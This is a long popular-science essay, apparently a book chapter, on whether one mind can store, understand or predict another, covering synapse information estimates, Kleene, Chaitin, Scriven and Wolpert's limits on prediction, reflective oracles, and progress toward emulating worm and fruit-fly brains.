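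The games that *ARC-AGI-3* rejected are a poor substitute, because the foundation sent them back to their developers for changes, and people often got stuck because the design was unclear. The version of Dubey and colleagues' game without visual clues comes somewhat closer, as does the simplified universal intelligence test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, who generated their patterns at random instead of choosing ones that people could solve.

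## Can one mind hold a complete description of another?

If people can come to understand anything, they can come to understand the human mind. According to a popular saying, they can't, because if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who wrote that his father, Emerson M. Pugh, had used it around 1938.

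The saying assumes, without proving it, that a brain can only understand brains simpler than itself. But the ability to understand might grow faster than complexity, so that brains beyond some threshold could understand others like them. Turing machines have such a threshold. The two-rule machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately can't simulate another machine from its rule table, but a universal machine with fewer than 30 rules can simulate any Turing machine this way, including itself.

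The saying is easier to test if we treat it as a claim about quantities. We can calculate whether one mind has room for a full description of another, and how long it would take to read that description.

### Storing another mind's state

Suppose that Ann and Bob each have a memory of *n* bits, which can be in any of 2ⁿ states. To hold a complete description of Bob's memory, Ann needs a different state of her own for each state his could be in. This takes all *n* of her bits, leaving none for thinking about Bob or even remembering whom she is describing. If she keeps ten bits for her own thoughts, she has only one description for every 1,024 states of Bob's memory, so by the pigeonhole principle some of his states must share a description.

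The proof is sound, but it covers only the case in which Bob's memory could be in any state. If a notebook is full of random digits, they won't all fit into a second notebook of the same size that already has some writing in it. But if every page of the first notebook contains the same shopping list, a few lines are enough to describe it. Whether Ann has room for a complete description of Bob therefore depends on how regular his mind is.

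### Reading a brain at ten bits a second

Even if Ann had room, she would have to take in the description. Its length depends on how many bits it takes to describe a synapse. LeCun assumed 32, but Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, derived a figure from measurements. They examined tiny pieces of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories, from three rats. In a few places the same nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have the same history of signals, so if the brain adjusts synapses precisely, they should be equally strong.

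A synapse's size is a good guide to its strength, and in 17 of these pairs the two sizes typically varied by only about 8 per cent. Across the sample, the largest synapse was 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range contains about 26 sizes that an observer could tell apart 69 per cent of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits, so describing the strengths of 10^14 synapses takes 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes.

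On reading speed, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected nearly a century of measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and concluded that people take in and act on only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards in a memory contest took 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so the rate was about 18 bits a second.

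At 10 bits a second, Ann would need about 1.5 million years to read the strengths of Bob's synapses, without stopping to sleep.

### Disputes over the two figures

Both figures are uncertain. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives the textbook range for the number of synapses as 10^14 to 10^15, so the reading might take ten times as long. Bartol and colleagues call 4.7 bits a minimum because more accurate measurements might reveal finer differences. They also measured only one region of the rat brain. But *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* describes how random changes in the number of receptors blur synaptic strengths and can erase stored information, so some of the detail in any snapshot is probably noise.

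A list of synaptic strengths also leaves out the wiring. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) shows that the storage needed depends on whether we record only which cells each synapse connects or also its position and size. Identifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, nearly eight times as many as recording the strength. A more efficient code would use fewer bits, since most connections are short, but the wiring might still take more space to describe than the strengths.

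*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits a second counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a key harder than necessary adds nothing. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, which would put Ann's reading time between 300,000 and 3 million years. The lowest rate is probably the fairest comparison, because it comes from a contest in which people memorise random binary digits, and a list of synapse strengths would be about as tedious.

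*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Since reading is a conscious task, his objection doesn't help Ann much.

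She would finish sooner if she could absorb information as fast as her eyes deliver it. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of 10^7 bits a second for the signals leaving one human retina, and at that rate the reading would take 18 months. But nobody has shown that people retain more than a tiny fraction of those signals. A brain implant might not help either. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with one would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can overcome the limit. These are predictions, but they rest on the same evidence as the estimate of 10 bits a second.

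### A shorter description

Zheng and Meister also give a reason to think that the full list of synapses contains far more information than anyone needs to know. Information enters a brain through the genes and the senses. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10^9 bits. A person who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years would add about 3 × 10^10 bits. The total is about 5 gigabytes, one ten-thousandth of what Zheng and Meister estimate the synapses could hold.

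This changes both calculations. In theory, one brain would have room for the contents of ten thousand others. The time Ann needs to read about Bob would fall to about 120 years, roughly a lifetime, with 19 years spent on the genome and a hundred on his experiences.

Zheng and Meister's estimate is probably too low for a complete description. Chance affects which connections form as a brain grows, so even two people with the same genes and experiences would have different synapses. Zheng and Meister could say that these differences don't matter, but they would have to show it. They also assume that experience changes the brain only at the rate people can consciously perceive. They defend this with the example of kittens that grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes. The kittens' brains rewired to some extent, but learning that lines lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180 takes only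 about two bits. This is a good answer for the general statistics of what animals see, but it's less clear that it covers learning to ride a bicycle, which involves the kind of unconscious control that Sauerbrei and Pruszynski have in mind.

The brain may also be unable to use its spare capacity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes the information an ideal observer could read by inspecting every synapse from the information a network can store and reliably retrieve through its own activity. Zheng and Meister themselves suggest that the brain may need its extra capacity because it stores things inefficiently.

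### Programs that contain their own description

A different argument holds that no system, whatever its size, can contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. The neuroscientist Pieter Goltstein mentions the philosophical claim that "a system cannot fully describe itself within itself" in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025).

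For computer programs, this claim is false. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved as much in 1938, about the time Pugh was telling his son that brains can't understand themselves. The trick works in English too:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction ends up with exactly the text they started from. The same words serve once as an instruction to follow and once as text to copy, so there is no endless regress. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that whatever one program can do with the text of another, some program can do with its own text, including printing it, counting its letters, or working through its steps one at a time.

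The theorem doesn't conflict with the pigeonhole principle, because a program can be much shorter than the memory of the machine that runs it. A laptop can store its own circuit design and operating system, but if its memory is already full of random data, it has no room for a second copy of that data. Similarly, a person might know how brains work in general without having room for everything in a particular brain.

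But a mind can contain a description without understanding it. Living cells use Kleene's trick when they follow their DNA as instructions and also copy it as text. Every neuron in Ann's head therefore contains a copy of the genes that guided the growth of her brain, and this has never helped her understand her brain. Kleene's theorem refutes one argument against self-understanding, but it gives no reason to think that people can achieve it.

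### Notes, computers and colleagues

People also don't have to keep everything in their heads. Fifty-nine terabytes fit on three large hard drives, and Ann could look up any synapse. She could also split the reading among ten thousand colleagues, who could get through the synapse strengths in 150 years, though each would have read no more than a ten-thousandth of the whole.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni thinks the real obstacle is this difference between what researchers in a field know collectively and what any one of them knows. In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, he supposes that neuroscientists currently know a thousandth of what there is to know about the brain. To learn the rest in 200 years, they would have to increase their knowledge by only 3.5 per cent a year, which he finds quite believable. But nobody could absorb the result, so researchers would probably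 go on asking questions that others had already answered, without recognising the answers.

This already happens with things less complicated than a mind. People understand how a 747 flies, even though no single engineer could describe every part of it.

### Understanding as compression

On one account, understanding data means finding a short description of it, which is why nobody needs the full list of parts. Maguire and Maguire (2011), in *Understanding the complexity of the mind*, give the example of the planets. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy described their movements with a complicated system of circles on circles, and Johannes Kepler replaced it with three laws. Kepler's theory is better because it is shorter, and because a pattern that compresses past observations can also predict new ones. The results of roulette spins and coin tosses have no such description.

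Some parts of the brain can be described very compactly. Zheng and Meister note that the human retina has many millions of neurons but only about a hundred types, spread evenly and connected according to type. Someone who knew the types and the rules for connecting them would know most of the retina's wiring. But in the fruit fly, many types have only two neurons, one on each side of the brain, so learning about one tells you only about the other.

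Maguire and Maguire suspect that the mind is more like the fly than the retina. They suggest that researchers found the easy patterns in the last century and that each further discovery will take more work and explain less. The mind may be what they call a "deep" object, one that people can keep simplifying forever. They present this as speculation and offer no measurements of the brain to support it.

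Their definition is also doubtful. The physicist Charles Bennett, whom they cite for the idea, called an object deep if even its shortest programs take a very long time to produce it. A complete table of perfect chess moves would be deep in this sense. It would be enormous and take far too long to compute, but a short program could generate it from the rules of chess. A mind could also be deep in Bennett's sense and still have a short description. Every finite object has a shortest description, so compression can't go on forever, though it is difficult to know when you have found the shortest one.

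### Chaitin's theorem

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that this difficulty is severe. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules from which a computer could derive every theorem. Suppose one fits into 10,000 bits. Could it prove that a particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity of more than 20,000 bits?

If the theory could prove that no program shorter than 20,000 bits prints a particular string, we could write a program that goes through every possible proof in the theory, stops at the first one that proves this about some string, and prints that string. The program would need the 10,000 bits of the theory and perhaps another 1,000 for the search. An 11,000-bit program would then print the string, which is a contradiction, so a theory that proves only true statements can't contain any such proof. Yet almost every string of a million bits has a complexity far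 above 20,000. The theory can't prove this of any of them, because a theory can't prove that anything is much more complex than the theory itself.

Chaitin's theorem limits only proofs that something has no short description, so it doesn't rule out a simple mind knowing other things about a complex one. Even a very simple theory can prove that a string of a million coin tosses is equal to itself, or that it contains more heads than tails.

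If human reasoning is equivalent to a formal theory, which philosophers dispute, then people may never be able to prove that the mind is too complex to simplify, even if it is. Maguire and Maguire partly anticipate this by suggesting that we treat the mind's complexity as an axiom instead of a fact to explain. But an assumption that nobody can prove is a poor reason to stop looking for a shorter description of the mind, because a researcher might still find one.

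They also argue that a system reaches a fundamental limit when it tries to process itself, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will finish. Those results show that a system can't answer some questions about itself, including some about what it will do. But the results don't prevent it from having a complete and correct account of its own structure, as Kleene's theorem shows.

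### Choosing a level of description

A complete description may not be the right place to start. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested some popular neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502, which early home computers and games consoles used. They simulated it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They knew every connection between the chip's about 3,500 transistors and could record every transistor at every moment, which is better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain.

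In one experiment, they copied the way researchers study brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time. They found some transistors whose loss stopped one game from running but not the other two. Each transistor does some small job, such as helping to add two digits, and disabling it stops only the games that need that job. A careless researcher might have wrongly concluded that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. They also found patterns in the data with other methods, but none of these methods revealed how the chip is organised.

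An engineer would explain the same chip by describing the registers that hold numbers, the unit that adds them and the circuit that decodes instructions, and would hardly mention individual transistors. So having a complete description of something is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. The study is weaker evidence about neuroscience itself, because researchers might invent better methods and a chip differs from a brain in many ways.

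Engineers designed the chip in layers so that they could think about one layer at a time, whereas natural selection had no reason to make brains easy to explain. Yarkoni doubts that some of the high-level questions neuroscientists ask have answers. For example, many researchers want to know the core function of the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people rest and let their minds wander. Yarkoni thinks it probably doesn't have one, because the network is a convenient summary of many different processes. An accurate account of these processes might be so complicated that it wouldn't feel like understanding.

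The neuroscientist Peter Dayan, one of the twelve contributors to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre collection, is more hopeful. He thinks there is essentially no chance of completely understanding the brain, but that a coarse and somewhat inaccurate model would answer most of the questions he cares about, including how to treat psychiatric illness. Another contributor, Arjun Bharioke, wants to be able to guess what a neuron will do from the activity of its neighbours. He wouldn't count making a replica as understanding, which implies that someone could copy a brain without understanding it.

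Dayan's standard seems reasonable, since people apply it to everything else. Nobody tracks the molecules in a tyre before deciding they understand why it is hard. Only research can settle how many good summaries of this kind the brain allows, but the retina suggests there are at least some. They will be least useful for the contents of one person's memory. Ann might use a theory to understand how Bob remembers his childhood address, but she would still have to ask him for the address.

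## Can one mind predict another, or itself?

Ann can predict Bob without a complete description of him. If he has ordered coffee every morning for a year, she can be fairly sure he will order it tomorrow. But it is easy to set up a situation in which she can't correctly tell him what he is about to do, however much she knows about him.

### A chooser who does the opposite

Bob has to press either a red button or a green one. Ann must first tell him which one he will press, and he has decided to press the other.

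| Ann's forecast | Bob presses |
|---|---|
| red | green |
| green | red |

If Bob hears Ann's forecast and always does the opposite, both of the forecasts she can give are false, even if she knows the position of every atom in his brain and has unlimited computing power. This is another diagonal argument, like the one showing that every predictor of sequences fails on some sequence. Ann would also fail to predict a lamp that turns green when it receives the signal "red" and red when it receives "green", so the argument doesn't show that Bob has free will or anything else unusual.

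The argument works only if Bob learns the forecast before he chooses, or can work it out by repeating Ann's calculation. If Ann seals her forecast in an envelope and Bob can't work out what she wrote, she could be right every time. Carol, who overhears Ann say "red", can also predict that Bob will press green, as long as he doesn't learn of Carol's prediction.

### Popper and MacKay on forecasts about oneself

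The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no calculating machine could do this for the world it belongs to, even if that world obeyed classical physics. One of his arguments is that a machine trying to keep a complete record of its own state must also record the act of recording, so it never catches up. Tristram Shandy, the hero of an eighteenth-century novel, has a similar problem, because he takes a year to write down the first day of his life.

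Kleene's theorem weakens this argument, because a program can contain its own complete description. But a version of the argument based on time still holds. If a machine simulates itself one step at a time, and each simulated step takes at least one real step, the simulation never gets ahead of the machine.

The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish "embedded" prediction, by a being inside the universe, from prediction by an observer outside it. They note that Popper separated determinism from predictability in a similar way. Every event might follow inevitably from earlier ones even if nobody in the universe could predict them all, so Bob can defeat Ann in a deterministic world.

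MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, asks what happens when people read forecasts about their own brains. A scientist can make some of these forecasts accurate by allowing for any effect that reading them has. For example, suppose reading a forecast of *f* breaths a minute makes you take 10 + *f*/2. A forecast of 16 would be wrong, because you would take 18, but a forecast of 20 would be correct.

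MacKay, a British brain researcher, thought this method must fail for the part of the brain that takes in the forecast, because believing the forecast would change that part and make the forecast outdated. The scientist could still make a valid forecast and keep it secret. But MacKay denied that the secret forecast would be "the truth", because the person it describes would be wrong to believe it, and he defined the truth as "something that anyone would be right to believe".

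This definition seems too strict. If it is raining and Bob hasn't noticed, Ann can correctly believe "it is raining and Bob doesn't believe it is", but Bob can't believe it without making it false. MacKay was also too pessimistic about the scientist. A note that reads "You are reading this note" correctly describes a state of mind that the note produces. Whether someone can read a correct forecast of their own choice depends on how they react to forecasts, and Bob can't because his reaction makes every forecast false.

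### Can people always avoid being predicted?

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, makes the stronger claim that even a secret forecast can be impossible. In one of his examples, an acquaintance says he knows whether you will marry someone. You might care more about proving him wrong than about making the best choice. If you tossed a coin, he would still be right half the time. But if you know everything he knows about you and have enough time to calculate, you can work out his prediction and do the opposite.

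Scriven concluded that nobody could rationally predict your choice from that information. He compared this result to Gödel's theorem, because learning more about a person makes new predictions possible but always leaves others impossible. His answer to Carol was that if Bob has a hundred buttons, she learns from Ann's forecast only which one he won't press. If Bob also wants to defeat Carol and knows what she knows, he can avoid both forecasts, and with a hundred buttons he can defeat up to 99 forecasters.

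In 1966, Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes Ann has enough time to finish her forecast. Otherwise, her failure would show only that she was too slow. The argument also assumes Bob has enough time to repeat her calculation. But the amount each has to calculate depends on how much the other does.

For example, suppose Ann predicts Bob by simulating him, and he works out her prediction by simulating her. If Bob takes a million steps to choose, Ann needs more than a million to simulate him. If she takes two million, he needs more than two million to simulate her, so they can't both finish. If Ann can calculate more than Bob, she finishes her prediction and he has no time to work it out. If Bob can calculate more, she runs out of time and has to guess.

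So for any forecaster there could be a chooser who defeats her, but Scriven needed one chooser who could defeat every possible forecaster. Any chooser could still face some forecaster who predicts him. Letting Bob calculate for as long as he likes doesn't produce such a chooser, because Ann could do the same, and then neither would ever stop.

Lewis and Richardson said that they saw no reason to believe the two can both finish, and that Scriven's conclusion was itself a good reason to reject the claim, but they offered no general proof against it. Their view seems right, because if Ann's method never fails and both of them finish, her forecast has to be both right and wrong. So people are not unpredictable in themselves. Someone can be unpredictable to one forecaster and completely predictable to another who has a faster computer and keeps quiet.

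### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert, who introduced the No Free Lunch theorems, has proved other limits that don't depend on who calculates faster. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) represents any physical system that predicts, observes or remembers as an "inference device". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) presents the theory more simply.

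The theory starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions:

- The setup function takes a history and gives the way the device is set up in it, including the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function takes a history and gives the device's answer, yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Here is a small example in which Ann forecasts the weather and there are only four possible histories.

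| Question | Weather | Ann's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | rain | yes |
| Will it rain? | dry | no |
| Will it be dry? | rain | no |
| Will it be dry? | dry | yes |

Ann is right in every history, so she "weakly infers" the weather. In general, a device weakly infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, the device has a setup with which it correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history that contains that setup.

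This standard is generous because a device can meet it by accident. If a device has a setup that happens to occur only on rainy days and always makes it answer no, Wolpert counts it as able to answer "Will it be dry?"

Even so, every device has some quantity it can't infer, such as its own yes-or-no answer. To infer that answer, Ann would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?"

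| Ann's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| yes | no |
| no | yes |

She is wrong either way, so no setup can guarantee a correct answer. The proof assumes nothing about Ann except that she answers yes or no, so it applies to every inference device.

So more computing power can't help. Wolpert points out that the result holds even for a device that can do things no Turing machine can. It also holds if the device answers after the event, or if its program already contains the correct answer, because the question is about the device's final output.

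Adding a second device doesn't solve the problem either. Bob may be able to infer Ann's answer, but Ann and Bob together, with a rule for deciding which of them speaks, form a larger device that can't infer its own answer.

Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", since no intellect inside a universe can infallibly predict everything about it. The qualification is important because the question Ann can't answer in the proof is very contrived, and failing to answer it doesn't make her worse at ordinary predictions, such as whether it will rain.

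### Two devices that infer each other

Wolpert proves that two devices can't both weakly infer each other's answers if they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

To see why, suppose Ann and Bob are distinguishable and can infer each other. Then Bob has a setup for the question "Is Ann's answer yes?" in which his answer always matches hers. Ann has a setup for the question "Is Bob's answer no?" in which her answer is always the opposite of his. Because they are distinguishable, some history contains both setups, and there their answers would have to be both the same and different. So at most one of them can infer the other.

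Devices that aren't distinguishable can weakly infer each other. For example, suppose a teacher always asks Ann and Bob the same question. When the question is "Is the other person's answer yes?", they both say yes on some days and both say no on others. When it is "Is the other person's answer no?", one of them says yes and the other says no. All their answers are correct. The contradiction never arises, because the teacher never asks them different questions.

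Strong inference is more like one computer emulating another. Ann strongly infers Bob if she can force him into any of his setups and correctly answer either question about his answer, "Is it yes?" or "Is it no?" In effect, she can give Bob any input and report what he does with it.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If Ann and Bob could strongly infer each other, Bob would have a setup that makes his answer the opposite of hers. Ann could force him into that setup while correctly answering "Is Bob's answer yes?", which makes her answer the same as his. Their answers would again have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

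### Good predictions without a guarantee

These theorems allow two devices to predict each other almost perfectly, but not without any errors. In a probabilistic version of the theory, Wolpert scores accuracy so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and proves that two distinguishable devices can both score arbitrarily close to 1. In the classroom, Ann and Bob could both score close to 1 if the teacher asked them different questions on only one day in a million, since they could both be right on every other day.

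The limit is tighter if their questions are independent. Suppose the teacher tosses one coin to choose Ann's question and another to choose Bob's. Then the product of their scores can't be more than 1/4. If they do equally well, each scores at most 1/2, which means being right three times out of four. This limit applies only when each is predicting the other's answer to a question about themselves. Bob can still predict that Ann will order tea while she predicts that he will order coffee.

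### Calculations with no shortcut

A more practical limit is that some predictions take too long to make. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For instance, some yes-or-no problems can be solved by a program in roughly *n*³ steps when the input has *n* bits, but no program can solve them in roughly *n*² steps.

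The proof uses a program that behaves like Bob. It reads the text of a faster program, runs that program long enough to get its answer to the same question, and gives the opposite answer. Every program in the faster class therefore disagrees with the slow one on some input, so none of them is a shortcut that always works. One might still work for most inputs. The theorem also doesn't establish whether any particular natural process, such as brain activity, has a shortcut.

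The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many natural processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do much faster than by following them step by step. His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which applies to a row of black and white cells. At each step, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. If the row starts with a single black cell, the sequence of colours that cell takes looks random, and nobody has published a way to find the billionth colour much faster than by working through the earlier steps.

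Some equally simple rules do have shortcuts. If a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black, the black cells match the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, and a short calculation gives the colour of any cell in the billionth row.

Irreducibility remains a conjecture even for Rule 30, and there is much less evidence that the brain is irreducible. If Bob's brain is irreducible, he may have to think for an hour to find out what he would decide after an hour's thought. Ann could still predict his decision if she had hardware that went through the same steps faster. She might also predict the outcome without predicting the steps, just as a beginner playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but knows who will win.

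### Reflective oracles

AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, can't reason properly about another AIXI. It considers only computable environments, and since AIXI isn't computable, none of its hypotheses describes the other agent correctly. Making the agents more powerful wouldn't solve this, because two agents that could predict each other perfectly would lead to the contradictions above.

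In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution called a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question has the form "Will this program output 1 with a probability of more than *p*?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

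This is enough to handle a program designed to make the oracle wrong. Suppose the program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

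The breathing forecast worked for a similar reason. When a quantity can take intermediate values, there is often a forecast of it that stays correct after people react to the forecast. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can satisfy these conditions for every program.

Scriven thought that a chooser could defeat forecasts about probabilities too. If Ann says that Bob will press red 70 per cent of the time, he can press it 30 per cent of the time. This method fails if she says 50 per cent, but Bob could then press red every time. A program can't defeat a reflective oracle this way, because the oracle answers only yes or no instead of giving the exact probability, and its answer at the critical point is random.

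Agents with a reflective oracle can therefore reason consistently about each other. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if their choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. If Ann knew Bob would choose heads, she would choose heads too, but then Bob would do better to choose tails. With a reflective oracle, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy. Here, each chooses heads half the time. They know each other's probabilities, but neither can predict which side the other will choose.

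No computer can run a reflective oracle, although Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that an algorithm can approach one by revising its answers indefinitely. People seem to play the equilibrium without one in some simple games. In a 2003 study of more than a thousand penalty kicks in professional football, the economist Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that kickers and goalkeepers chose left or right in close to the equilibrium proportions, and that the order of their choices looked random.

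## How would a brain be emulated, and how far has the work got?

A forecaster with a fast enough computer could in theory predict Bob by running a copy of his brain. Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2008 how researchers might make such a copy, and the main steps haven't changed since:

1. Preserve and scan the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop mostly thought that the images would have to show details 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick. A brain 15 centimetres long would make three million slices. Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can measure its activity afterwards, and damaged slices leave gaps.
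2. Trace the wiring. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. It sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins two neurons together, and any errors that people miss give the model the wrong connections.
3. Work out how each cell and synapse behaves. The images show shapes and positions but very little chemistry, so researchers have to estimate the rest.
4. Run the model. A computer calculates each neuron's activity from its inputs, then does the same for the next moment. Whatever the equations leave out is lost, and at present they usually leave out neuromodulators.
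5. Connect the model to a real or simulated body, which supplies its senses and carries out its movements. A crude body deprives the brain of signals it would normally receive, such as hormones.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, called the third step, turning a scan into a working model, the hardest part to forecast.

### What a scan doesn't show

If the images show ten synapses from neuron A to neuron B, we still don't know the exact strength of each synapse, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily B fires, among other things (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

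The images also don't directly show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. For the fruit fly, researchers trained an AI system to guess from the images which chemical each neuron releases. Knowing the chemical is usually enough to tell, but the same chemical can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on their receptors. Newer methods can label receptors and other proteins in the tissue.

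Researchers can fill some of these gaps by recording the neurons while the animal is alive. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempt covered about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain. Recordings on this scale typically capture one to 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch every spike.

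Even a perfect recording may not reveal how a circuit works. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Researchers can find out which by silencing A and seeing whether B still fires. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want far more experiments that use light to switch chosen neurons on and off.

### The roundworm

Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. Researchers have since mapped the wiring of about ten worms. Models that combine this wiring with a simulated body can reproduce some simple behaviours, but none can reproduce everything the worm does. Sceptics often ask why anyone should expect to emulate a human brain when researchers haven't managed to fully emulate a worm in forty years.

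Schons (2026) writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that it is unusually hard to record neural activity in worms. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice the head's width every second and twists its body into loops, so software loses track of which neuron is which. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in immobilized worms and less than a third in freely moving ones.

This is a reasonable explanation of the delay, so the failure to emulate the worm doesn't prove that emulation is impossible. But the explanation also implies that a complete wiring diagram was not enough to emulate even one of the simplest nervous systems known.

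### What the fruit fly's wiring can predict

Models of the fruit fly have done better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult brain, based on its connectome. Each model neuron adds up its inputs while slowly leaking charge, and fires when its charge reaches a threshold. When one neuron fires, its effect on another is:

effect = sign × number of synapses × constant

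The sign is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it. For example, if A has ten excitatory synapses on B and C has four inhibitory ones, one spike from each adds 10 − 4 = 6 times the constant to B's charge.

Mineault points out how crude this is. Every neuron had the same threshold, leak rate and signal delay, although real neurons differ. The constant was also the same for every synapse, and the researchers found its value by trial and error.

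They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and noted which others fired. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste in living flies and that flies need to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would activate the mouthpart muscles, and the researchers tested this by using light to switch on the same neurons in real flies. The model had similar success with the circuit flies use to clean their antennae.

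Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the model predicted a simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. But the 2024 model had no body, so the figure can't mean it behaved like a fly 95 per cent of the time. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model didn't fly, socialise or learn.

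Getting correct predictions from so few adjustments is still impressive, and it suggests that the wiring alone determines a good deal about simple responses. This may be less true of people. Mineault notes that wiring varies little between flies, whereas learning does more to shape the mammalian cortex.

Another 2024 model covers the fly's visual system. Its builders kept the measured wiring and had a computer adjust the unknown properties of the cells until the network could detect motion. The adjustment didn't use recordings of neurons, but the model's predictions matched such recordings across dozens of experiments, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. This is a promising way to fill in what a scan leaves out, at least where researchers know what a circuit is for.

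### An "uploaded" fly and a walking worm

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors".

The company had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how the two exchange signals. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events such as touching food into electrical currents in the model's sensory neurons. Activity then spreads through the connectome, and the program reads it from a handful of neurons. Two of them control turning, another sets the forward speed, and another extends the mouthparts. A separate model supplies the visual signals.

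People chose which neurons in Eon's model would control which movements, and the simulated body, NeuroMechFly, could already walk and groom without any connectome. DigitalToo's claim that nobody programmed the behaviour by hand is therefore misleading. Eon's model also doesn't seem to have had a ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries signals from a real fly's brain and helps to coordinate its legs. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the body's built-in gait could turn even a noisy signal into a step, so a viewer can't tell how much the connectome contributed.

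Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls its virtual fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, who had urged it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Critics wanted to see, for example, whether the model had the moving bump of activity that tracks which way a real fly is facing. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had released code for the brain model but not for the new part, the model's connection to the body.

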